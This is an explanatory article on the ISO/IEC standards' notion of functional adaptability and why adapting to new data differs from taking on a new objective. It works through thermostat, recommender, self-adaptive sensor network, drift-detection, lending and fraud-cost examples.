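# Functional adaptability and changes to an AI system's objectives

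## The distinction and the terms it uses

Two international standards bodies use the term "functional adaptability" for how accurately an AI system takes in information from data, or from its own past actions, and uses it in later predictions. Coping with a new objective is a different ability, where an objective is whatever people judge the system's results by. A system can have very good functional adaptability and still be unable to cope with a new objective.

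To hold a room at a steady temperature, the heating has to replace the heat that the house loses. Roughly, that loss grows in proportion to the gap between indoors and outdoors:

P = k × (S − O)

Here P is the heating power, S the temperature the residents have set, O the temperature outside, and k a measure of how leaky the house is. A learning thermostat has no preset value for k and estimates it from its own readings. If O is 0 °C, S is 20 °C and k is 200 watts per degree, the house needs 4,000 watts. Suppose the owners insulate the loft and k drops to 150. For a few days the thermostat supplies too much heat and the room gets warmer than S. Then its estimate of k adjusts and the heating settles at 3,000 watts. This is adaptation because the thermostat has updated its estimate of k while S has stayed the same.

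If the residents now decide that 17 °C is warm enough, they have changed the objective. The formula still works with the new number (150 × 17 = 2,550 watts), but a person set the 17 by turning a dial, whereas the thermostat could find the new k from the temperature readings.

The idea is older than AI standards. In the 1970s the American organisational theorist Chris Argyris used a thermostat to explain two kinds of learning he saw in companies. In single-loop learning, people detect and correct an error without changing their goals or policies, much as a thermostat switches the heat on in a cold room. In double-loop learning, they also question the goals, which in the thermostat example means asking whether the room should be at that temperature. The parallel with AI is close but not exact, because Argyris wanted organisations to examine their own goals, whereas in the usual problem with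 an AI system, somebody outside it has already chosen a new goal.

### The note in TS 25058

*Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), usually cited as TS 25058, makes the distinction for AI systems in a one-sentence note. SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), prepared the document. It belongs to SQuaRE, a family of standards for specifying and evaluating software quality, and gives guidance without exact thresholds because these vary from system to system.

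The note is in clause 6.4, which first recommends that an AI system have some mechanism for adapting to changes in production data, the data it receives in actual use. The clause allows two mechanisms: a model that learns continuously or by reinforcement (trial and error, with a numerical reward), or an automated workflow that retrains the model. The note then states, "Functional adaptability does not necessarily adapt to changes of the system objectives", and gives the reason that "these changes potentially transform the functional state of the system". The rest of the clause describes a feedback loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, and then how to evaluate the result.

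The grammar is slightly off, because functional adaptability is a quality and a quality cannot adapt. The sensible reading is that a system can have high functional adaptability and still fail to adjust when its objectives change.

By "necessarily", the committee means that a system's adaptability is not enough to infer that it can take on a new objective. The committee does not rule out that an adaptable system might also do so. The thermostat does both, using an estimation routine for k to adapt and a dial for S to take on a new objective. A manufacturer could have built either without the other, so a buyer who wants a system that accepts new objectives has to ask about that separately.

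The word "potentially" qualifies the reason, and that also seems right. Lowering the target from 20 °C to 17 °C changes one stored number and leaves everything the thermostat has learned about the house as useful as before. Suppose instead that the residents want the lowest heating bill rather than a steady temperature, and their electricity price varies by the hour. The thermostat then needs a feed of prices, a forecast of the weather, and a way to weigh an hour of cold against the money it saves. The room's closeness to 20 °C no longer measures how well the thermostat is doing. Both are changes of objective, but most engineers would use a word like "transform" only for the second.

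The text around the note supports this reading. Clause 6.4 recommends evaluation that measures how well a system adapts "to a new dataset", but includes no test with a new objective. Under Clause 6.2, on functional correctness (whether the system's results are correct and precise enough), evaluators should choose measurements according to the type of problem and "the stakeholders' objectives". Clause 6.4 reuses those measurements for adaptability. If those objectives change, the measurements may no longer be suitable, and a good score would be little evidence that the system can do the new job.

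It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on the note, because ISO's drafting rules allow a note to give additional information but not to impose a requirement, and TS 25058 is itself only guidance. The committee also gives no argument beyond the half-sentence about functional state. The note is a caution to evaluators, and whether it holds for a given kind of system depends on how that system works.

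### What counts as functional adaptability

A companion standard, *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023), defines functional adaptability as how well an AI system can "accurately acquire information from data" or from the results of its earlier actions, and then use that information in later predictions. The definition doesn't mention objectives, so the criteria for a good prediction have to come from somewhere else.

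The committee says that functional adaptability is broader than continuous learning, which is training that carries on while a system is in operation. Its example is a system that switches between classification models in response to events in its environment. A traffic camera, for instance, could have one model for daylight, another for darkness, and a light sensor that selects between them. Neither model learns after installation, but the camera as a whole counts as functionally adaptive. The example fits the formal definition a little loosely, since all the camera "acquires" is a reading from a light sensor. It better fits the committee's description elsewhere in the same standard, of a system adapting itself to the changing environment around it.

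ISO/IEC TS 25058 is narrower on this point. Clause 6.4 allows two mechanisms, learning in operation and retraining, and the camera uses neither. A system can therefore satisfy the definition in 25059 without the mechanisms that TS 25058 recommends. This difference matters little for the question of objectives, because switching to the night model changes how the camera recognises a lorry but its task is still to recognise lorries.

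Functional adaptability is easily confused with an older software quality called "adaptability". The older term comes from ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, and TS 25058 covers it in a separate clause under portability, along with how easily people can install or replace a product. The 2023 revision of the general model renamed portability "flexibility". arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page from a software-architecture project, describes flexibility as the degree to which a product "can be adapted" to different or evolving hardware, software or usage environments. Programmers rely on adaptability in the older sense when they rework an accounting package to run on a new operating system, whereas functional adaptability concerns what the system does for itself once it is running.

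Neither quality clearly covers a change of objective. The closest fit in the general model is probably maintainability, which arc42 describes as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product, since engineers who give a system a new scoring rule are modifying it. The committee does not draw this connection in the note, but it would explain why a good result for functional adaptability leaves open the question of changing the objective, because the evaluator was assessing a different part of the quality model.

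### Functional state

The note's reasoning depends on the phrase "functional state", which the published clause does not define. TS 25058 has no definitions of its own and takes its vocabulary from six other documents. One of them, 25059, is the source of the term "functional adaptability", but the terms it adds do not include "functional state".

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200; ISO/IEC, 2024), another specification from the same subcommittee, deals with how a person or another outside agent can intervene in an AI system. It defines a system state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation", represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics, and a function as a "defined objective or characteristic action" of a system or one of its components. Combining these definitions gives a working definition of a system's functional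 state as the set of internal parameters and observable characteristics through which the system performs its function at a given time.

ISO and IEC have not adopted that wording, which extends TS 8200 somewhat. The example states in TS 8200 are coarse: a computer training a model and then saving it to disk, or a vehicle going from low speed to high speed. It advises designers to pick states that are meaningful for the system's business logic and last long enough to test. The working definition goes down to the parameters themselves, where learning happens. TS 8200 allows for this by describing the states as a mapping from a continuous space of parameters to a discrete set. It also notes that with deep learning some states may always remain unidentified, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance.

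(A reader who goes to TS 8200 should also know that "adaptation" has a special sense there. It means an unsettled period within a change of state, when, for instance, a car that is speeding up adjusts its stability control until it reaches high speed.)

The thermostat's internal parameters include both the estimate k and the target S, and its observable characteristics include the room temperature and how hard the heating runs. ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives a similar example, an air conditioner whose control depends on both the current temperature and the target temperature. Because a system's parameters can include estimates as well as targets, a changed parameter is not by itself evidence of a changed objective. Learning a new k also changes the functional state, and retraining a large model on new data can change millions of parameters without changing its objective.

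This leaves a gap in the note's argument, at least as the committee wrote it. If adaptation also changes the functional state, then the fact that a new objective changes that state cannot explain why adaptability doesn't cover new objectives. The definition of function could repair the argument. If a function is a defined objective, then a system with a new objective has a new function, but its parameters were adjusted towards the old one. More adjustment of the same kind would only make them fit the old function better. "Transform" then refers to a change in what the parameters are for, regardless of how many of them change.

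The repair depends, though, on which half of the definition, "objective *or* characteristic action", is applied. Under the second half, a thermostat set to 17 °C performs the same function as one set to 20 °C, because both regulate temperature. Only a larger change, such as the move to minimising the bill, would give it a new function on that reading. The committee may have written "potentially" with something like this in mind, but the text does not make that clear.

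### The second editions

Both 25058 and 25059 were under revision as of June 2026, according to ISO's list of SC 42 projects.

The new 25059 is further along. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and in June ISO/IEC still listed the project at the close of that vote. arc42 refers to an "FDIS", a final draft, which would put the standard close to publication, but the arc42 page is undated and ISO's June listing does not confirm it. Part of the text that went to the vote is available through CEN, the European standards committee. *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* keeps the 2023 definition of functional adaptability word for word, and again explains that it is wider than continuous learning, with the same example of switching models. The revision mainly brings the model into line with the 2023 versions of the general software standards, and adds environmental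 sustainability and a separate quality model for AI services. The service model includes "customizability", the degree to which a provider can tailor an AI service at its users' request. This is closer to a quality for accepting new wishes than anything in the first edition, but it applies to services and is separate from functional adaptability. The draft still does not define functional state. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

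The German standards institute DIN lists the project as *ISO/IEC AWI 25058* and gives 25 July 2025 as the start of the revision. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as an approved work item, an early stage, with a working group draft. Drafts at that stage normally circulate only inside the committee, so it is not yet known whether the note will survive. The new title begins "Measurement and guidance", and the edition is due to include quality measures as well as advice. The title also drops "TS", which suggests that the committee is aiming for a full International Standard. If functional adaptability gets a numerical measure, the caution in the note will matter more than it does now, because people can easily quote a number without its caveats.

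### Three senses of "objective"

So far "objective" has meant whatever people judge a system's results by. This definition works for the thermostat because the temperature the residents want, the temperature the device stores and the temperature its behaviour aims at are all 20 °C. In trained systems, these three can differ.

Suppose a news app has a system that recommends articles. The publisher built it to keep readers informed, which is its *intended purpose*, the use for which people built, approved or bought the system. (Legislators have their own definitions of this term, which matter for compliance.) Nobody can write "informed" directly into a program, so the engineers have the system rank articles by how likely a reader is to click on them, and they score it on the clicks it gets. The click score is the *specified objective*, the written form of the purpose that the system works with.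 In other systems, the specified objective might be a loss function (a formula for the size of a model's errors), a reward, a rule or an instruction in plain language.

Headlines that make people angry get a lot of clicks, so training leads the model's parameters to give weight to the features of such headlines, and the app soon fills with outrage. The system's *learned objective* is what its behaviour actually pursues. "Pursues" here describes a pattern in what the system does, whether or not the system wants anything.

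At this point it is hard to say whether the learned objective is clicks or outrage, because both descriptions fit the system's behaviour as long as outrage brings clicks. Telling them apart requires a situation where it doesn't. Suppose the publisher launches an edition for accountants, who scroll past angry headlines. If the system, before any retraining, keeps promoting those headlines and loses clicks as a result, outrage is the better description. If it switches to tax news because it had learned what different kinds of reader click on, it was pursuing clicks all along and the fault lies in the specified objective, which calls for a different remedy from the first case.

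Feedback makes the problem worse in either case. The app collects clicks only on articles it has shown, so its past selections shape the data it learns from next. ISO/IEC 25059 warns that in this sort of loop, a system's earlier decisions can reinforce an initially uncertain path, and high functional adaptability can then make unhelpful outcomes more likely. The standard therefore does not treat functional adaptability as a simple scale from bad to good.

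"The objective changed" can describe different events, depending on which sense of "objective" is meant. The publisher might decide that the app should now sell subscriptions, without anyone changing the ranking formula. This changes the intended purpose but not the specified objective, so the system will keep getting better at attracting clicks, and an evaluator who measures clicks will judge it highly adaptable. Or the engineers might replace clicks with readers' own ratings of how much they learned from an article, which changes the specified objective but not the purpose. The learned objective will not change until the system trains on the new ratings, and even then it may not fully match them.

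The note in ISO/IEC TS 25058 does not specify which of these it covers. It uses the phrase "system objectives", whereas clause 6.2 uses "stakeholders' objectives". The contrast, if the drafters intended one, points to the specified objective, which engineers put into the system. The note is also easiest to defend in that sense. But the publisher's change of mind about subscriptions is harder to handle in practice, because it leaves no trace in the system.

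## How a system adapts to new data under a fixed objective

As long as nobody changes the objective, adapting is a fairly well understood routine. In TS 25058, ISO/IEC recommends an adaptation loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, traces the scheme to IBM's work in the early 2000s on computers that manage themselves. Engineers in this field divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, and the managing system, which contains the loop, watches it and changes its settings. (TS 25058 calls the loop itself a "managed system". This looks like a slip, because its description of the monitor step uses the term in the usual way.)

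Engineers usually build the loop like this:

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Readings from the managed system and its surroundings | Up-to-date knowledge: a shared store of data and models |
| Analyse | The knowledge and the adaptation goals | A decision on whether to adapt, and an estimate of how each available configuration would perform |
| Plan | The estimates and the adaptation goals | The best configuration and the changes needed to reach it |
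| Execute | The list of changes | New settings in the managed system |

The loop takes the adaptation goals as input at two points. In TS 25058, the plan step selects the best option "based on the adaptation goals", and no step produces a goal. Mahdavi Hezavehi's definition of a self-adaptive system also includes "taking a set of adaptation goals as input".

*Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three common types of goal. A threshold goal keeps a quantity above or below a limit, an optimisation goal makes it as large or as small as possible, and a set-point goal keeps it close to a given value, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the paper's design, the goals stay as people wrote them, even though they share a store with the sensor readings, which the monitor step refreshes in every cycle.

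### The loop at work in DeltaIoT

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built a network called DeltaIoT to test loops of this kind. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) uses a version with 15 small battery-powered sensors spread over the computer science campus. They record temperatures, detect whether rooms are occupied and control access to laboratories. Each sensor sends its data by radio to a central gateway, and the more distant ones relay theirs through other sensors. A stronger signal loses fewer packets (the small units in which data travels) but drains the batteries faster.

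The network has two goals. Average packet loss over 12 hours should be at most 10%, and energy use should be as low as possible. Weyns and Iftikhar wrote both goals into the loop before they started it, the first as a constant with the value 10. They later added a third goal, for delay. The environment varies. Weather and nearby WiFi interfere with the radio links, and the motion sensors send more data when more people walk past.

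The loop runs every nine and a half minutes. In the monitor step, it collects the noise level on each link and the traffic from each sensor. In the analyse step, it checks whether any of these, or the network's performance, has changed significantly. If so, it calculates how much power each link needs for the signal to exceed the noise and lists the possible routes. Three of the sensors have two onward links each and can split their traffic between the two links in six ways, from all on one to all on the other in steps of 20%. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations. The loop runs simulations to estimate the packet loss and energy use of each.

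The plan step applies the goals in order. It first discards every configuration with an estimated loss of 10% or more, then picks the remaining configuration with the lowest energy use. In one cycle that Weyns and Iftikhar describe, the network was losing 11.3% of its packets and using 12.88 coulombs (a measure of charge drawn from the batteries). The planner chose a configuration with an expected loss of 9.5% and an expected use of 12.75 coulombs. Any loss under 10% meets the first goal equally well, so the planner did not seek a lower one. The execute step then sends the new settings to the sensors. If no configuration passes, the loop defaults to full power and sends every packet along every available link.

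That fallback is also how engineers often run such networks permanently, so Weyns and Iftikhar used it as the non-adaptive comparison. Each approach ran for 12 hours on the physical network:

| | Mean packet loss | Mean energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting, full power | 2.6% | 17.2 coulombs |
| Adaptive loop | 4.9% | 12.5 coulombs |

The loop saved about 27% of the energy and stayed well within the limit on packet loss. A second 12-hour run with the same two goals gave similar results, with 5.78% of packets lost and 12.47 coulombs used. The saving somewhat overstates the loop's advantage, because the fixed setting is deliberately wasteful and a skilled operator could probably have found a more efficient one by hand. The fixed setting also lost fewer packets. The goals as written give no credit for reducing loss further once it is below 10%, but someone who wanted as few lost packets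 as possible would have preferred the fixed setting.

Two systems with the same objective can differ in how well they adapt. Weyns and Iftikhar also ran a loop with the same goals but a slower method of analysis, which checks each configuration exhaustively. It checked only about 8 of the 216 configurations in the eight minutes available, and ended with a loss of 6.1% and an energy use of 13.3 coulombs. The faster loop needed 37 seconds on average.

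### Learned predictors and three kinds of drift

The engineers of DeltaIoT built the simulation models by hand. Many AI systems instead learn a predictor from examples. Suppose a lender has a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Call the information on the application form *x*, the true outcome (repayment or default) *y*, and the model's prediction *f*(*x*). A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's expected loss at time *t* is its average penalty over all the cases it could meet at that time:

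R_t(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows the distribution p_t

Training is a search for a model *f* with a low expected loss. The loss function ℓ is the specified objective, and drift is a change in the data distribution p_t. When the model adapts to drift, *f* changes to suit the new p_t while ℓ stays the same.

Drift can affect different parts of the distribution.

**Drift in the inputs** is a change in p(x), the mix of applicants. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of the total. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the self-employed come to make up half of all applicants, it rises to 0.125, although each applicant is as predictable as before. Researchers call this drift "virtual" when the relation between input and outcome stays the same, even though it can increase the model's errors.

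**Drift in class frequencies** is a change in p(y), the overall share of repayers and defaulters. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, and 40% of defaulters but only 10% of repayers have missed a phone bill. By Bayes' theorem, an applicant with a missed bill has a 17% chance of defaulting. If a recession doubles the default rate to 10% and missed bills remain as common within each group, that chance rises to 31%. A model that still estimates it at 17% will approve too many loans.

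**Drift in the relation of input to output** is a change in p(y|x), the chance of each outcome for a given application. If the government suspends repayments on student loans, applicants with large student debts may become much safer borrowers, though their forms look the same. (A lender who redefines "default" also changes this relation, but by a decision of its own.)

These kinds overlap. In the recession example, class frequencies change first, and then the relation changes as well. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) both make this point in general terms. The distinction is still useful because it affects what a monitoring system can detect.

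### Detecting drift

If the correct outputs (the labels) arrive soon after the predictions, the usual method is to track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain. This method detects change indirectly. Iovine and colleagues stress that the detector responds to a particular model's errors, so its performance depends on that model. They tested three well-known detectors, each with three different learners, on a stream of artificial data that changed gradually. The detectors missed between 20% and 80% of the changes. One, DDM, missed 40% with one learner and 80% with another. In their larger test, with ten detectors and 16 datasets, gradual drift was again harder to detect than sudden drift.

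The lender may also have to wait years to find out whether someone repays. Without those labels, a detector can compare new applications with those in the training data. This can detect drift in the inputs, but it cannot detect a change that affects only the outcomes.

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, introducing changes at known points. One detector that uses only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the researchers suddenly shuffled the order of the input columns. It came almost last, with an average rank of 13.1, when they instead relabelled all the members of one class and left the inputs alone. SEED, the best detector for sudden relabelling, tracks the model's errors and so needs labels. *What Changed?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different input-only detector, which missed every change in the relation between input and output.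 It proposes a monitor that uses two signals to distinguish the types of drift. The monitor made no mistakes on the benchmark streams, but it responded more slowly, and those streams are much simpler than a lender's data.

The other difficulty is false alarms. A detector typically raises an alarm when a score it computes passes a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower threshold catches drift earlier but gives more false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms that is popular in credit scoring, gave an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records. With 200 records it gave 1.6 false alarms on average, and with 250 or more it gave almost none. The older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave less than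 one false alarm a month at every batch size and still caught most large shifts.

Singh's study is small, with one dataset and drift in only one feature (age). It concludes that a standard correction for running many tests reduces false alarms, but its detailed results are identical with and without the correction. The finding about small batches is much clearer, and a small lender could easily have only 50 applications a day.

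Real data may be harder still. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their datasets before adding drift, to remove any existing changes, and assumed that labels arrive immediately. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data. On two streams in their original order, these detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs even when the change being tested for was absent, partly because the streams contained other drift. Setting thresholds on data in the original order stopped these alarms, but the detectors then missed almost every change. As of late 2026, detectors are most dependable when drift is sudden and labels arrive promptly, and a lender cannot count on either condition.

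### What an update changes

Once someone (or an automatic rule) decides to act on drift, there are several ways to update a model.

*Retraining* fits the model again on a newer set of examples and can change all its parameters. Engineers have to choose how far back the examples should go, since old ones may make the model less accurate and a short window may leave too few. According to TS 25058, a model retrained every hour needs little computing power to make predictions but a good deal to retrain, and the two tasks may compete for the same computers.

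*Online updating* changes the parameters a little after each new example. A common rule is

θ_new = θ − η × ∇ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is a small step size, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. (The loss has to be smooth for this, so the simple count of right and wrong answers won't do.) The new example provides *x* and *y*. The function ℓ, which determines what counts as an improvement, is the same before and after the update.

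*Model switching* changes which model is in use without changing any model's parameters. The traffic camera does this with its day and night models, and the lender could do it with one model for ordinary times and another for recessions. Switching is quick and needs no new labels, but it only helps with conditions that somebody prepared for.

Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish parametric changes, which adjust the numbers inside a model, from structural changes, such as adding layers to a neural network or replacing it with a decision tree. They also mention catastrophic forgetting, a well-known risk of continual updating in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new data. For example, a lender's model that had adapted to several good years might be useless in the next recession.

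Good detection does not guarantee good adaptation. Some researchers judge a detector by whether retraining after its alarms improves the predictions, but Cerqueira and colleagues object that this mixes up the detector's quality with the model's ability to learn.

### A second loop, and the person in it

A loop can use a learned model in its own analysis, for instance to avoid simulating every configuration. That model can become outdated too. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (2022) proposed a second loop on top of the first to deal with this. The second loop stores the data the first has encountered, looks for data unlike anything in the store, and updates the learned model accordingly. The software of the network and the first loop does not change.

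The second loop needs more help from a human operator in some applications than in others. Gheibi and Weyns summarise two early applications. In one, a source of radio noise in DeltaIoT came and went, and the second loop handled this without help. In the other, a gas delivery station used sensors to identify the type of gas in a tank, and the sensor readings slowly drifted. A person had to test some samples chemically to supply the correct labels, so the researchers designed the second loop to request as few labels as possible.

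In their own experiment, which uses a simulated DeltaIoT with 16 sensors and 1,296 configurations, the operator has a different role. Instead of using the 10% limit, stakeholders rank regions on a chart of packet loss against energy use, and the first loop looks for a configuration in the best region available. After 250 cycles, conditions in the network change, as they might if building work began nearby, and many configurations now fall outside all the ranked regions. The second loop checks for this every ten cycles. If more than 20% of the recent results fit no known region, it draws new regions around those results and shows the operator the new regions. The operator can correct their boundaries and then place them in the ranking.

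Average packet loss after the change was 17.96% with the operator's input and 38.04% without it. An ideal classifier that knew all the regions in advance lost 17.65%. Before the change, all the versions lost about 10%. The second loop could find the new regions by itself, but it had no ranking for them, so the first loop did not take them into account. Gheibi and Weyns conclude that operator feedback is "essential".

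That may be too strong. The "operator" in these tests was part of the simulator, which ranked new regions automatically by a fixed order of preference, such as low packet loss first and low energy use second. If the first loop had stored that order, it could presumably have ranked the regions itself. It needed help because its designers had recorded the stakeholders' wishes only as a ranking of the regions known at the start. A real operator might also make mistakes or take days to reply. The benefit also depended on the order in which regions appeared. The researchers tried six orders, and in three of them the versions without feedback did about as well. The stakeholders' preferences stayed the same within every test, so even here the operator was helping the network pursue an existing objective in unfamiliar conditions.

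### When adaptation reinforces its own mistakes

DeltaIoT's data comes from outside conditions, such as the weather, that its packet routing does not affect, but the news app's past selections shaped its later data. The warning in ISO/IEC 25059 concerns this kind of feedback. The standard adds that high functional adaptability can reinforce people's existing biases in the same way.

The lender illustrates this because it sees repayment only from the applicants it approved. Suppose it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%, and estimates that chance for each occupation from its own records. It has just begun lending to freelance musicians, of whom 94% would in fact repay. It updates its estimate after 20 loans, and if three have defaulted, the estimate is 85% and the lender stops lending to musicians. Three or more defaults will occur by chance a little over one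 time in ten.

From then on the lender gets no more data about musicians, so it can't correct its estimate. An overestimate would not last. If only 85% of musicians would repay but 19 of the first 20 did, the lender would continue to approve them, see more defaults, and lower its estimate. The mistakes that persist therefore tend to be the ones that lead to rejection. If the lender already tended to distrust musicians, its records will now seem to justify this.

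The loss function has not changed, but the lender can now measure it only on approved applicants. The loss among them may look excellent, even though the aim was a low expected loss across all applicants. A drift detector is unlikely to help, because the error rate among approved borrowers has not risen and the mix of applicants is the same as before, at least until musicians learn that they will be rejected and stop applying.

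Faster adaptation makes this worse. If the lender waited for 200 loans to musicians before updating, the chance of wrongly shutting them out would fall to about one in a hundred. Updating after 20 lets it respond sooner to real changes, but on weaker evidence, and if it shuts musicians out, it stops learning whether they would repay. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repay. Some will default, so the lender has to decide how much money it is willing to lose to get this information.

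## Why new data does not supply a new objective

From its records, the lender can work out how often musicians repay, but not how much money it should be willing to lose to find out. Decision theory keeps these two questions apart. In its standard model, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of *a* = Σ p(s | x) × u(a, s), summed over the possible states *s*

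Here *x* is the information the agent has, p(s | x) is the probability it gives to each state of the world, and u(a, s) is how good the outcome is if the agent does *a* and the state turns out to be *s*. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on whether language models act on the beliefs they report, calls p the agent's beliefs about the unknown state and u its preferences over outcomes. Two doctors who agree on every probability may still treat the same patient differently if one worries more about side effects.

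Data can correct a probability. If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance on each of a hundred days and it rains on thirty of them, the forecasts were too low. A utility measures how much someone values an outcome, not how likely it is, so weather data can't show that a person is wrong to dislike getting wet.

### A fraud classifier with two costs

Suppose a bank has a classifier that estimates *p*, the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, and flags suspicious payments for a check. A false alarm costs c_FP, a missed fraud costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a payment then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

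p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general threshold that also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Only the relative size of the costs matters, so doubling both changes no decision.

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 9, the threshold is 0.1. Now suppose new managers care more about customers whose cards fail at the till, and decide that a missed fraud is only four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold becomes 0.2. For a payment with p = 0.15, the expected costs are:

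| | Flag | Let through | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud costs 9 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Flag |
| Missed fraud costs 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Let through |

If the engineers retrain the classifier but leave the old costs in place, it will keep flagging this payment however much data arrives. More data brings the estimate of *p* closer to the true value of 0.15, which is above the old threshold of 0.1. More data may even make the decisions slightly worse, since a less accurate classifier would sometimes have estimated *p* below 0.1 and let the payment through.

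Bayes' theorem gives the same result in general terms. Let *D* be the bank's payment records, including which payments turned out to be fraudulent, and let *c* be the cost of a missed fraud. Then

p(c | D) ∝ p(D | c) × p(c)

As long as the bank's costs don't affect which payments customers and thieves make, p(D | c) is the same for every value of *c*, and the formula reduces to p(c | D) = p(c). Someone who is unsure about the bank's costs will be just as unsure after reading a million payment records.

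Practitioners therefore take the costs as given. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial that uses card fraud as its example, describes the task as finding the best decisions for "some given 'utility function' or 'business metric'".

Some costs are partly matters of fact, though. Elkan gives dollar values for a card company's decisions. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the company should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only if it is above 23%. The company could check the $20 for annoyance against data on how many customers leave after a refusal, and correct that cost if the average loss turned out to be $35.

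That correction works because the company has already decided to judge its results by profit. Given that objective, the $20 is an estimate of a means to profit, and it can be wrong. The customer data would not show that the company ought to care about profit alone, or how much weight it should give to a stranded traveller who stays a customer anyway.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its thresholds for removing posts in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. In January 2025, the company announced that its systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, though the higher thresholds were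 not the only cause, because Meta had also switched off some systems and given others more signals to work with. The data gave Meta's managers an estimate of the error rate, but they had to decide for themselves whether it was too high. Managers who were more worried about harmful posts could have read the same estimate and left the thresholds alone.

### Two causes of the same behaviour

A change in the bank's costs can have the same effect on its decisions as a change in the world. This is easier to see with odds, p/(1 − p), than with probabilities. The bank flags a payment when p/(1 − p) > c_FP/c_FN.

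Let π be the share of all payments that are fraudulent, and let L(x) be how many times more common a payment like *x* is among frauds than among legitimate payments. By Bayes' theorem,

p/(1 − p) = L(x) × π/(1 − π)

Putting this into the rule, the bank should flag a payment when

L(x) > (c_FP/c_FN) × (1 − π)/π

Suppose 2% of payments are fraudulent, so that (1 − π)/π is 49. Under the old costs the cut-off for L(x) is 49/9, or about 5.4. Under the new costs it is 49/4, or 12.25. But the cut-off also rises to 12.25 if the costs stay as they were and the fraud rate falls to about 0.9%, because (1 − π)/π is then about 110, and a ninth of that is 12.25. The payment in the example has an L(x) of about 8.6, so the bank flags it at first and lets it through after either change:

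| | Fraud rate | Cost of a missed fraud | Threshold for p | p for the example payment | Cut-off for L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 5.4 |
| Costs change | 2% | 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 12.25 |
| Fraud becomes rarer | 0.9% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 12.25 |

This assumes that frauds have become less common but otherwise look the same as before. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) makes the same assumption and gives a correction that works for any number of classes without retraining the classifier. The correction multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

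Engineers sometimes use the equivalence on purpose. Many learning methods produce a classifier with a built-in threshold of 0.5, and Elkan proves how to shift it by changing the mix of training examples. To get a threshold of 0.1, the bank would keep every fraudulent payment but only one in nine legitimate ones. The classifier would then flag payments as if a missed fraud cost nine times as much as a false alarm. The bank's costs are now part of its training data, but only because an engineer put them there. A colleague who later restored the true proportions to correct the data would remove the costs from the system. Elkan advises against the technique for two standard families of learning method, on which it has little effect, and recommends training on the data as it comes and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

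Although the two changes lead to the same flags, the bank can find only one of them in its payment data. Saerens and colleagues describe a procedure that estimates new class frequencies from unlabelled cases, and a statistical test for whether the frequencies have changed. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied it to data with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting the network's outputs with that estimate raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share would have given 94.0%. The test detected the change in all ten runs at every altered proportion, and gave no false alarms when the proportions matched those in training.

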